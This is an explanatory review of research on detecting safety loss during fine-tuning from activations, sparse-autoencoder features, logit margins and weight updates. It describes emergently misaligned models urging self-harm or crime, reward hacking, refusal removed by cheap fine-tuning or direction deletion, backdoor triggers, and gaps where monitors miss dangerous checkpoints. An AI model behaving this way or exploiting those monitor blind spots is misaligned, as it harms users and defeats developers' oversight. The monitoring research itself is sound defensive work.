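# Internal signals as leading indicators of safety loss during fine-tuning

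## What does it mean for safety to erode inside a model?

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Later stages of training turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Companies and hobbyists often train the assistant further on their own data, which can weaken its safe behaviour even when the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intended to weaken it.

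Researchers usually detect safety loss by asking the model questions and judging its answers. They can also measure the numbers the model computes internally before it produces an answer. If those numbers shift while the answers still look fine, they could serve as an early warning. This idea relies on an account of safety loss usually called erosion, in which further training wears down internal structure that earlier safety training put in place. Parts of that account have decent support, but researchers disagree about what exactly wears down.

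### The parts of a fine-tuning experiment

This further training is called fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the model's weights after a small batch of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Most of the experiments discussed here use a method from *LoRA* (2021) that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, in each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at a given step. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples, so repeating a run with a new seed changes those choices.

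A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers also called activations (5,120 of them in the Qwen models discussed below). A direction is a line through the space of those numbers. Researchers commonly find one by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made the idea famous in safety work by showing that deleting one direction from the activations of chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. "Single" now looks too strong, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

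An activation projection is how far a hidden state extends along a direction. The model's final layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. An internal signal is any number computed from activations, weights or logits rather than from a judgement of finished answers.

A behavioural evaluation, by contrast, samples a model's answers to fixed prompts and scores them, usually with another model as judge. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a typical one in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run with five seeds. Each run made five passes through the data, with a checkpoint saved after each pass. They tested every checkpoint on 440 unsafe instructions and used a judge model to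 mark whether each answer gave substantial help. In every case, the fine-tuned models helped considerably more often than the originals. When they instead trained one of the models on its own answers to the training questions, the harm score rose far less, so the new content seems to cause more of the safety loss than the training process itself.

### Two different failures

The simpler failure is that the model stops refusing harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, made it answer nearly any harmful request. Training on ordinary data such as Alpaca also weakened safety, but less. The paper suggests this may happen because the model forgets its safety training or because the pull towards helpfulness outweighs the pull towards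 harmlessness.

In a newer and much larger experiment, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it starts planning the robbery, whereas a version trained for 200 steps on grade-school maths problems still declines.

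In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow, bad data leads to bad behaviour well outside the training domain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount the original experiment in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity when asked questions unrelated to programming. Domingues and colleagues reserve the term for a rise in misaligned behaviour on prompts and content outside the training domain, and they exclude cases where the model has merely become less competent.

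A model that has lost refusal explains how to rob a bank when a user asks, whereas an emergently misaligned model may suggest robbing one to a user who never mentioned crime. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, and it listed robbing a bank first.

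Emergent misalignment also appears inconsistently across questions and models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tried the insecure-code recipe on 12 open models, and only two showed the effect on both seeds tested.

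### Giordani's case for erosion

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argued that emergent misalignment is an old behaviour coming back. The study compares three finished versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model trained from it, and an insecure-code model, which is the instruct model fine-tuned on code with security holes. If fine-tuning erodes what instruction training added, the insecure-code model should resemble the base model.

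In one test, Giordani ran the same harmful reply through the instruct, base and insecure-code models. In the reply, a model asked for a wish says it would like to be able to kill humans who are dangerous to it. Giordani then summed the log probabilities each model gave the reply's tokens. The instruct model gave the text lower and lower probabilities as it grew more unethical. The base and insecure-code models gave it much higher probabilities, which were strikingly close to each other. Predictions for the next word after "I wish I could" showed a similar pattern. The instruct model concentrated probability on words like "help", while the other two spread it over more words, including "control" and "erase".

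Giordani then compared activations by subtracting, at each layer, the base model's average hidden state on insecure-code examples from the instruct model's. The result is a direction that represents what instruction training changed. When all three models are projected onto this direction, the insecure-code model stays close to the instruct model in the early layers but moves back towards the base model from about layer 30. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a compatible pattern for refusal, with the strongest degradation in mid-to-late layers.

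One proposed explanation for the breadth is that a single internal direction helps suppress both insecure code and toxic chat. Training that weakens it for code would then weaken it for conversation as well. Giordani split the difference between instruct and base activations into its main components, separately for insecure code and toxic chat. The second-largest component for code closely matched the largest for toxic chat.

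Giordani's gradient comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. It compared training gradients, the weight changes each example would produce, for insecure code and for the same code with a prompt saying it was for teaching or testing. The two sets appeared to point in opposite directions, but Giordani had first subtracted the overall mean, which puts the averages of two equal-sized groups on opposite sides of zero however similar the groups are. Nadaf measured how strongly a first training step on each version pushes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards misaligned answers. Across 75 groups of prompts, the measurements for the two versions correlated at 0.99, and the version without the stated purpose pushed only slightly harder. Giordani describes the gradient results as only suggestive in an appendix.

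Giordani writes that the insecure-code model's activations "gradually drift" towards the base model and that the shifts "compound over time". These phrases describe change across layers, from layer 30 upwards, as one finished model processes a single piece of text, rather than change during training. The analysis includes no checkpoints between the instruct model and the insecure-code model. The projection might have fallen by step 50 of training and harmful answers begun at step 150, or the answers might have gone bad first. Either history could end in the same final weights, and Giordani's plots would look identical. The paper therefore gives a reason to think an internal signal exists, but it can't show that the signal moves before behaviour does.

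### Erosion of what?

There is a more basic problem, visible in Giordani's own appendix. The reversion towards the base model also shows up on harmless text. These are the average log-probabilities that the three models gave to whole answers, over 400 examples from each dataset (closer to zero means more likely):

| Answers from | Instruct | Base | Insecure-code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |
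| Insecure code | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 |
| TruthfulQA (harmless) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |

The instruct model assigns a lower probability than the base model to all of the text, including correct answers about what happens when you swallow watermelon seeds. The projections behave the same way on harmless datasets. Giordani takes this to mean that the erosion is general. A more modest reading is that the instruct-minus-base direction captures everything instruction training changed, including tone and formatting as well as safety. A fall along that direction doesn't show which of these was lost. The comparison also lacks an obvious control, a copy of the instruct model fine-tuned on secure code.

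Results from other models are ambiguous. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment during insecure-code training (a correlation of −0.60, which held after controlling for model size). This fits erosion, since a model can lose only the alignment it already has. But they caution that the correlation may just reflect how sensitive a model is to fine-tuning in general, and a model that starts with a higher score also has more room to fall.

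Wang and colleagues repeated their bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment can't simply be the undoing of refusal training. Giordani could answer that even this model had gone through instruction training of some kind, whose effects could still erode. Base models are a cleaner test because they haven't had that training. Schreiber and Goldstein saw a significant effect in two of them, but on only one of two seeds in each.

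The main competing explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from an instruct model before any harmful training, by contrasting prompts that described the speaker as reckless with prompts that described the speaker as careful. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is stronger causal evidence than anything in Giordani's paper, but it comes from one model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow training task.

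The two accounts may well describe the same change, but they suggest different measurements. The erosion account suggests looking for a fall along a direction that safety training built, while Nadaf's suggests looking for a rise along a direction that existed before fine-tuning began.

The evidence is more specific for loss of refusal after harmless training. For each original model, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier that uses hidden states to predict whether a request is harmful, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, it separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, the models whose refusal had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original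 separation, compared with 87% in the others.

In these models, fine-tuning therefore appears to weaken the step from detecting a harmful request to refusing it, rather than the detection itself. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches much the same view through a geometric argument, locating the damage in an output-side mechanism that routes harmful requests to refusals. However, on requests from unfamiliar sources, the separation at the request itself fell to a median of 84%, and a classifier of this kind shows what the hidden states contain, which may differ from what the model uses. Still, the request's last token is probably the wrong place to look for an early warning of refusal loss, since almost nothing changed there in this experiment.

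### Why not just test the answers?

Cost is the main reason not to test a model's safety at every checkpoint during fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues studied mainly two small models, yet they collected 432 sets of answers to their 440 prompts, or about 190,000 answers to generate and judge. They note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the expense. Testing every checkpoint of every run would cost many times more.

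Training loss is the easiest signal to monitor because every run already records it, but it is a poor indicator of safety loss. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) counted a checkpoint as dangerous when more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. A monitor based on training loss missed 47% of those checkpoints. Their own monitor reads activations, which takes relatively little compute. It runs 115 neutral prompts through the model at each checkpoint and needs no generated answers or judge, although calibrating it beforehand requires behavioural tests.

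Behavioural evaluations can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of a thousand, a test of 440 single answers has roughly a 64% chance of missing it. Some failures are rare only on the prompts that testers use. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers under the standard evaluation. But with a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training data, it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the same eight questions.

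## Which internal signals can be measured, and how?

Developers can measure four kinds of internal signal: the projection of a model's activations onto a chosen direction, the features that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder finds in those activations, the model's output scores, and its weights. These signals require different kinds of access to the model, and they don't always agree.

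### Activation projections

For its refusal direction, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* contrasts 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones, at one layer and one token position. If m₁ is the average hidden state for the harmful set and m₀ for the harmless set, the direction, rescaled to length one, is:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

The double bars mean length. The projection of a hidden state h is the dot product h·d, which multiplies the matching entries of h and d and adds up the results. To follow a fine-tuning run, a developer averages the hidden states over a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint, projects the average onto d, and subtracts the starting model's value. Nghiem and colleagues also divide by the length of the starting average, because typical lengths differed by a factor of about 80 across their models:

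drift = (hₜ·d − h₀·d) / ‖h₀‖

Here h₀ is the average for the starting model and hₜ the average at step t.

In a toy model with two numbers per hidden state, let d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. If the average activation starts at (5, 10), its projection onto d is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If fine-tuning moves the average to (4, 7.5), the projection falls to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 8.4, a change of −2.6. The starting average has a length of about 11.2, so the drift is about −23% of that length.

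Some researchers instead use the cosine similarity between h and d, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does. This divides the projection by the current length of h, so it measures only the angle. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In the toy example, the projection falls by almost a quarter while the cosine rises slightly, from 0.984 to 0.988, because the activation mostly shrinks and hardly turns. Transformers rescale the hidden state before each layer processes it, so overall shrinkage may matter less than the projection suggests. *RefusalGuard* tracks both quantities, which seems sensible.

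### Choosing the layer, token and prompts

Every layer and token position gives a different direction. *Refusal in Language Models* computes a candidate for each layer at each of the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. It keeps the candidate that best stops refusals when deleted and causes them when added, while changing other behaviour little. Nghiem and colleagues also chose their layers by steering the model along candidate directions, and settled on layer 14 for Llama and Mistral, 16 for Qwen and 21 for Gemma. Their monitor combines seven directions for traits such as honesty and harmlessness. When they tried other layers, it worked about as well on Llama and Gemma but noticeably worse on Mistral and Qwen.

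Studies also differ in which token position they read. Nghiem and colleagues read the final input token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the final token for Qwen3-8B but the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B. The choice can determine whether a monitor detects any change. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the loss of refusal showed up mainly after the end of the request.

Researchers use the prompts to define the direction and then to measure drift along it. To define it, most work on refusal contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts requests the model refused with requests it didn't. The two contrasts overlap heavily in a well-behaved model, which refuses most harmful requests and few others. But if fine-tuned models still recognise harm after they stop refusing, a direction built from harmfulness may partly track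 that recognition rather than refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that safety and content-policy refusals grouped together, apart from refusals where the model lacked an ability or the question was too vague. A monitor for safety loss should therefore use safety refusals.

Nghiem and colleagues vary the system prompt instead of the request. For harmlessness, they ask the same 30 questions under each of ten system prompts, five that tell the model to be safe and five that tell it to ignore safety. Their 115 neutral measurement prompts include a request to explain how neural networks learn and a message from a user who feels lonely. Prompts like these are suitable for detecting emergent misalignment, but harmful requests are the more natural choice for detecting loss of refusal.

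The wording of the system prompts also affects the measurements. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 of Nghiem and colleagues' prompts, the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the original ones, and 0.65 at worst. The monitor still ranked checkpoints almost as well, but at the same alarm threshold it missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints, up from 1.8%. So a threshold set with one group of prompts shouldn't be reused with another.

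### Why freeze the direction?

Nghiem and colleagues extract their directions once, before fine-tuning, and never update them, which makes projections from different checkpoints comparable. Suppose a developer re-estimated the toy direction partway through training and got (0.8, 0.6). The projection of an average activation still at (5, 10) would fall from 11 to 10 only because the direction had changed.

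Re-estimating the refusal direction during fine-tuning measures whether the model still separates harmful from harmless requests along the same line. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models during ten passes over a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. At several checkpoints, they extracted the direction again and computed its cosine similarity with the original. The direction turned steadily away from the original, changing most sharply in the first pass and drifting strongly in the deeper layers.

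*RefusalGuard* does both analyses with several refusal directions at once. For the frozen version, it projects activations onto the space spanned by the original directions. For the re-estimated version, it finds new directions at the checkpoint and computes one minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new spaces, which is zero when the spaces coincide.

A rotated direction doesn't necessarily mean weaker refusal, because the model could refuse just as reliably using the new direction. The cosine could also miss weaker refusal. Du and colleagues rescale every direction to length one, so their cosine would stay at exactly 1 even if the gap between harmful and harmless activations shrank by more than half without changing direction. They have some evidence that the original direction matters. When they added a training penalty that kept projections onto it close to their initial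 values, the direction rotated less and the models stayed safer. But that penalty acts on projections onto a frozen direction, so the result supports tracking those projections at least as much as re-estimating the direction.

Measurements can also be noisy if the refusal direction is updated during fine-tuning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) first tried this for its defence method, but the direction became very unstable and was hard to keep passing the addition and deletion tests. The paper went back to a direction computed in advance. A frozen direction may stop fitting a model that has changed a lot, but its meaning doesn't shift between checkpoints.

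### Sparse-autoencoder features

A projection can only detect changes along directions that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a much longer list. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

The directions v are fixed after the SAE is trained, while the weights f change with every token and are nearly all zero. Each direction with its weight is a feature, and many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, turns the 4,096 numbers in a Qwen3-8B hidden state into about 65,000 features. Only 50 or 100 of them, depending on the version, are active at each token.

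A developer can measure the change in a feature by running the same prompts through the starting model and a checkpoint, then subtracting the feature's average weight in the starting model from its average weight in the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues did this for 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked the features by how much each one's average weight rose after training on incorrect answers and kept the top 1,000.

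A rise alone is weak evidence that a feature causes misalignment, because fine-tuning on bad car advice would presumably also raise features about cars. So Wang and colleagues tested each candidate feature by steering. They added its direction to the original model's activations to see whether misaligned answers appeared, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether those answers went away. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects, including one they named "toxic persona". The names are interpretations of the texts that activate each feature most, so they could be wrong.

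This procedure starts from models that are already misaligned, so a developer who wants to monitor a new run first needs at least one misaligned model to know which features to watch. Wang and colleagues report that one such model is enough to identify the most relevant features.

An SAE is also unlikely to learn a feature for something rare in its training text. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. The SAE's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when the concept appeared in 1% of examples instead of half. Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a rarer concept leaves more room for false alarms, but monitoring for rare misbehaviour has the same problem.

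Nghiem and colleagues tested SAE features as an alternative to their trait directions, and the SAE features missed 32% to 42% of dangerous checkpoints. This is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because their SAE had 256 features and the one for GPT-4o had about 8,000 times as many.

Whether a developer can use this method depends mostly on whether a suitable SAE exists. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists public collections for Llama-3.1-8B and for the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen families. It also provides SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. These partly fill a gap in *Qwen-Scope*, where six of the seven models are base models, because safety monitoring usually starts from an instruction-tuned model.

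### Logit margins

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) defines a refusal–affirmation logit gap, computed from the logits for the first token of an answer. The gap is the highest logit among a list of refusing openers, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", minus the highest logit among a list of complying openers, such as "Certainly" and "Here's". When the gap is positive, the top refusing opener is more likely than the top complying one.

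They measured this margin on 520 harmful prompts in three small models, comparing each base model with its aligned version. These are the medians:

| Model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | +14.8 |

Alignment training raised the margin on at least 97.5% of the prompts in every model, but the scale of the margin differs between models. A fall of three points would put the Qwen median below zero but leave the Llama median above nine. A Gemma model that reverted completely to its base version would still have a positive median. It therefore makes more sense to compare a margin with the same model's starting value than with zero.

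Suppose fine-tuning lowers the margin on one prompt from 3.2 to 0.8. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the answer still opens with a refusal. A behavioural evaluation that uses greedy decoding, as the one in *Refusal in Language Models* does, would probably record no change. But if we consider only the two tokens in question, the probability of refusing is

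1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

which drops from about 96% to 69%. With ordinary random sampling, the complying token would now win almost a third of the time, compared with about one time in 25 before.

This example shows why a margin can warn early and why the warning is less impressive than it looks. The margin comes from the same probabilities that produce the answer, so anyone could estimate it without the logits by sampling the first token often enough. It therefore lies between the internal and behavioural measures, and some of its advantage comes from measuring behaviour more finely. A projection at a middle layer is further removed from the answer and can change without affecting it.

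A margin also covers only the first token. When Li and Liu checked refusals under greedy decoding, the first token was on their refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model. Most of the exceptions were longer openings that took several tokens to reach the refusal. Fine-tuning could make such openings more common, and the lists would then need revising.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses a related score that compares the probability of the refusing tokens with that of all other tokens. This score needs no list of complying openers, but it counts any refusal that starts with an unlisted word as compliance. It also needs a separate list of refusing tokens for each language.

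Emergent misalignment has no equivalent pair of opening words that separates harmful replies from harmless ones. When a user needs money, a model that suggests robbing a bank may start its reply with the same word as one that suggests freelancing. The closest substitute is the measure Giordani used, the total log probability that a model assigns to a fixed harmful reply.

### Weight-based signals

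Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the most direct signal is the weight update, ΔW = Wₜ − W₀, the difference between the current weights and the weights before fine-tuning. For LoRA, ΔW is the product of the two small adapter matrices, up to a scaling factor. Measuring it doesn't require running the model on any prompts.

The size of the update is a poor guide to safety loss. Nghiem and colleagues measured it with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An alarm based on the total norm missed half of the dangerous checkpoints, while one that used a separate norm for each layer missed 17%.

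In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, so that some adapters learned to prefer the more harmful answer and others the less helpful one. The two kinds had identical size profiles at the same number of training steps, likely because size mostly reflects how long training has run.

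The direction of the update is more specific. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, apply the contrast behind activation directions to weights. They run two small fine-tunings, one that induces a behaviour and one that induces its opposite, and subtract one set of final weights from the other. The result, w, is a direction in weight space. To monitor a new run, a developer flattens its update into one long vector and computes the cosine:

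similarity = (ΔW·w) / (‖ΔW‖ ‖w‖)

Leaving ‖ΔW‖ out of the denominator of the cosine similarity gives a projection, which also grows with the size of the update. Fierro and Roger report preliminary evidence that similarity to an "evil" weight direction can reveal emergent misalignment.

The cosines can be small. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compared the updates from a safety-weakening method and from a matched harmless run, both after 25 steps, with updates from training on harmful data. Against one harmful reference, the cosines were 0.13 for the safety-weakening run and 0.04 for the harmless one. Against another, they were 0.23 and 0.20, which hardly differ. Two random vectors with millions of entries would have a cosine very close to zero, so even the harmless run shared something with the harmful ones, perhaps only the general effects of fine-tuning. These figures cover only the 5%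 of weights in each value matrix where the two runs differed most. A developer monitoring a single run could not select those weights this way without a matched harmless run.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces an Overlap Score that doesn't require reference runs. The paper computes gradients on 100 safe answers and combines them into a matrix F, the Fisher information, which estimates how much each combination of weight changes would affect the model's probabilities for such answers. The score is vᵀFv, where v is the flattened and compressed update. It is high when the update moves weights that safe answers depend on. Because the score squares the movement, an update that strengthened refusal could score as high as one that weakened it.

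The score was tested on two small models and seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, it was clearly higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for harmless data. It didn't pick out 100 Alpaca examples chosen because they tend to damage safety, and with LoRA the pattern was no longer clear.

Even in the positive result, the score seems to have sorted the datasets by type better than it sorted the models by harm. Fully fine-tuning the Qwen model on 100 harmless maths problems raised its harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, not far below the 3.78 it reached after training on risky financial advice.

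Springer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to hope for early warning. Under fairly strong assumptions, they prove that early in training, movement along safety-sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and loss of alignment at least as fast as the fourth power. If both grew at exactly those rates, then halfway to any given point, the movement would have reached a quarter of its size at that point, and the loss of alignment a sixteenth. Their fine-tuning experiments don't test this because they compare finished models.

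Researchers can also train a classifier on many features of the update. Paul did this with 38 adapters, using the size of each update, how evenly it spread across directions, and how well those directions matched a harmless average. The classifier separated harmless from drifted adapters perfectly, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance on harmful requests. But all the harmless adapters came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and most of the drifted ones came from preference training, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method rather than drift. It failed completely on adapters made in a third way, rating every one of them healthier than every preference-trained adapter. It also perfectly separated the two kinds of reversed preference, which is a cleaner comparison, but that test included only five adapters.

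Zhong and Raghunathan use weight changes to monitor activations. They split the update to each of two matrices per layer into its strongest patterns, keep 20 output directions per matrix, and compare every token's activation with those directions. The method flags any input that falls outside the normal range. It needs no training data and no guess about what changed. It caught 93% to 100% of inputs containing a backdoor trigger (a hidden phrase that switches off a model's safety behaviour) and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of harmless inputs.

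But the method evaluates individual inputs, and a developer watching for safety loss needs a number for the whole checkpoint. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that it also misses any fine-tuning that leaves those two matrices unchanged. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, trained only the query and value matrices in their LoRA runs, so the difference this method relies on would be zero however misaligned the model became.

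### Access and cost

| Signal | Access | Preparation | Work at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation projection | Hidden states | A few hundred prompts for the direction, plus steering tests to choose a layer | One pass over the measurement prompts |
| SAE feature | Hidden states and a matching SAE | Steering tests to choose features, and training the SAE if none exists | One pass over the prompts, plus the SAE |
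| Logit margin | Logits of the first answer token | Lists of refusing and complying openers | One pass over harmful prompts |
| Weight cosine | Starting and current weights | At least two reference fine-tunings | Arithmetic on the weights, no prompts |

The model reads a prompt in one forward pass without generating an answer, whereas *Refusal in Language Models* generates up to 512 tokens per answer in its behavioural evaluation.

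Calibrating an alarm takes much more work. Nghiem and colleagues used behavioural evaluations of 624 checkpoints from 48 training runs. That effort is only worthwhile for a developer who expects to do many similar runs.

Customers who fine-tune a closed model through a company's service usually can't access its weights or hidden states. They may still be able to measure the margin between a refusing and a complying first token if the service returns log probabilities for the most likely first tokens, since the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. But such services tend to return only a few tokens. If a model refuses firmly, the complying token may not be among them, so customers might not be able to measure the margin until it has already shrunk.

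## What must a signal do to count as a leading indicator?

A useful signal has to come before the behaviour it warns of and meet several other conditions. An alarm that goes off at the first step of every fine-tuning run will precede every loss of safety, but it is useless to the developer because it goes off whether or not the model loses safety. The word "before" also needs some care, because researchers use it in three different ways.

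### Three senses of "before"

To help someone watching a fine-tuning run, a signal must change at an earlier training step than the model's behavior. If it moves 100 steps before harmful answers appear, the developer has 100 steps to stop the run or look more closely.

A signal can also respond at a lower dose (a smaller share of harmful or incorrect examples in the training data) than behavioural tests do. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a separate model on each of several mixtures. The projection differs from that of a clean run once 5% of the examples are bad, while behavioural tests detect nothing below 25%. The projection is therefore more sensitive, but we can't infer that it moved first during the 25% run, because every model in the comparison has finished training. A model trained at a low dose also differs from an early checkpoint of a high-dose run. At a dose of 5%, the other 95%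 of the examples may keep pulling the model back towards good behaviour, so it might never misbehave however long training continued.

The last meaning of "before" is at an earlier token in the same answer. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three small models on examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the work well. They trained classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features to estimate the probability of reward hacking at every token. During step-by-step reasoning, this probability started high and declined in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen.

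Wilhelm and colleagues describe their monitor as giving an earlier signal than tests of finished outputs. The individual token estimates do come earlier, but the monitor's verdict is an average over the whole stretch of reasoning, so it is available only when the reasoning ends. All the models had finished fine-tuning, so the results don't show what changed first during training.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, did something similar with output scores. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, calculates a margin between complying and refusing tokens at every step of an answer, whereas Li and Liu's gap covers only the first token. They applied it to four chat models facing jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.77. AUC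 is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule that cut answers short based on the margin reduced the attacks' success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%.

That is useful for blocking harmful answers, but Park and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the models, so they couldn't observe whether the signal changes before a model becomes unsafe during training. A monitor that recognises every harmful answer by its fifth token could still start working only 200 training steps after the model became unsafe.

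### Onset and lead time

Onset is the first checkpoint at which a measure crosses a threshold fixed in advance. Lead time is the difference between two onsets, counted in training steps:

lead time = behavioural onset − signal onset

Lead time is positive when the signal crosses its threshold before the behaviour does. Nghiem and colleagues place behavioural onset at the first checkpoint where misalignment exceeds 6%. Their monitor converts its seven projections into a predicted misalignment rate, so the signal's onset is the first checkpoint where that prediction exceeds 6%.

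The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can measure a lead. Nghiem and colleagues took readings every 10 steps. If a signal's true lead is 4 steps, and the onsets fall at random points between checkpoints, about 60% of runs will show a lead of zero and 40% a lead of 10. The mean is still 4, but the median is zero. *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) describes the same problem in economic data. If one series follows another by one time unit, but the statistician samples both only every two units, the relationship can look instantaneous.

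Noise causes the opposite problem. Onset depends on the first crossing, so every extra checkpoint adds a chance of a false crossing. If each reading has an independent 5% chance of a false crossing, a run with 13 checkpoints (the number Nghiem and colleagues used) has a 49% chance of at least one. Readings from neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

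An average lead time also leaves out every run in which behaviour never crosses its threshold. If the signal fires in such a run, it is a false alarm and has no lead time, so studies need to report the false-alarm rate alongside the average lead time.

### Five criteria

A signal's onset should precede behavioural onset when both thresholds have the same false-alarm rate. Lowering a threshold makes its onset earlier, so if a projection alarm fires in 20% of harmless runs and the behavioural alarm in 1%, the projection's lead may only reflect its lax threshold. Researchers can correct for this by running harmless fine-tunings and setting both thresholds so that each is crossed in the same share of runs, say 5%.

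False alarms should be counted by run, because counting them by checkpoint penalises a signal for giving early warning. If an alarm fires at step 50 in a run that becomes dangerous at step 80, the readings at steps 50, 60 and 70 all count as false positives. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor flagged five safe checkpoints in its main test, all from runs that later crossed 6%, so the monitor raised no false alarms when counted by run. But only 12 runs stayed safe, and a monitor that gave false alarms in 20% of safe runs would still have about a 7% chance of giving none in 12.

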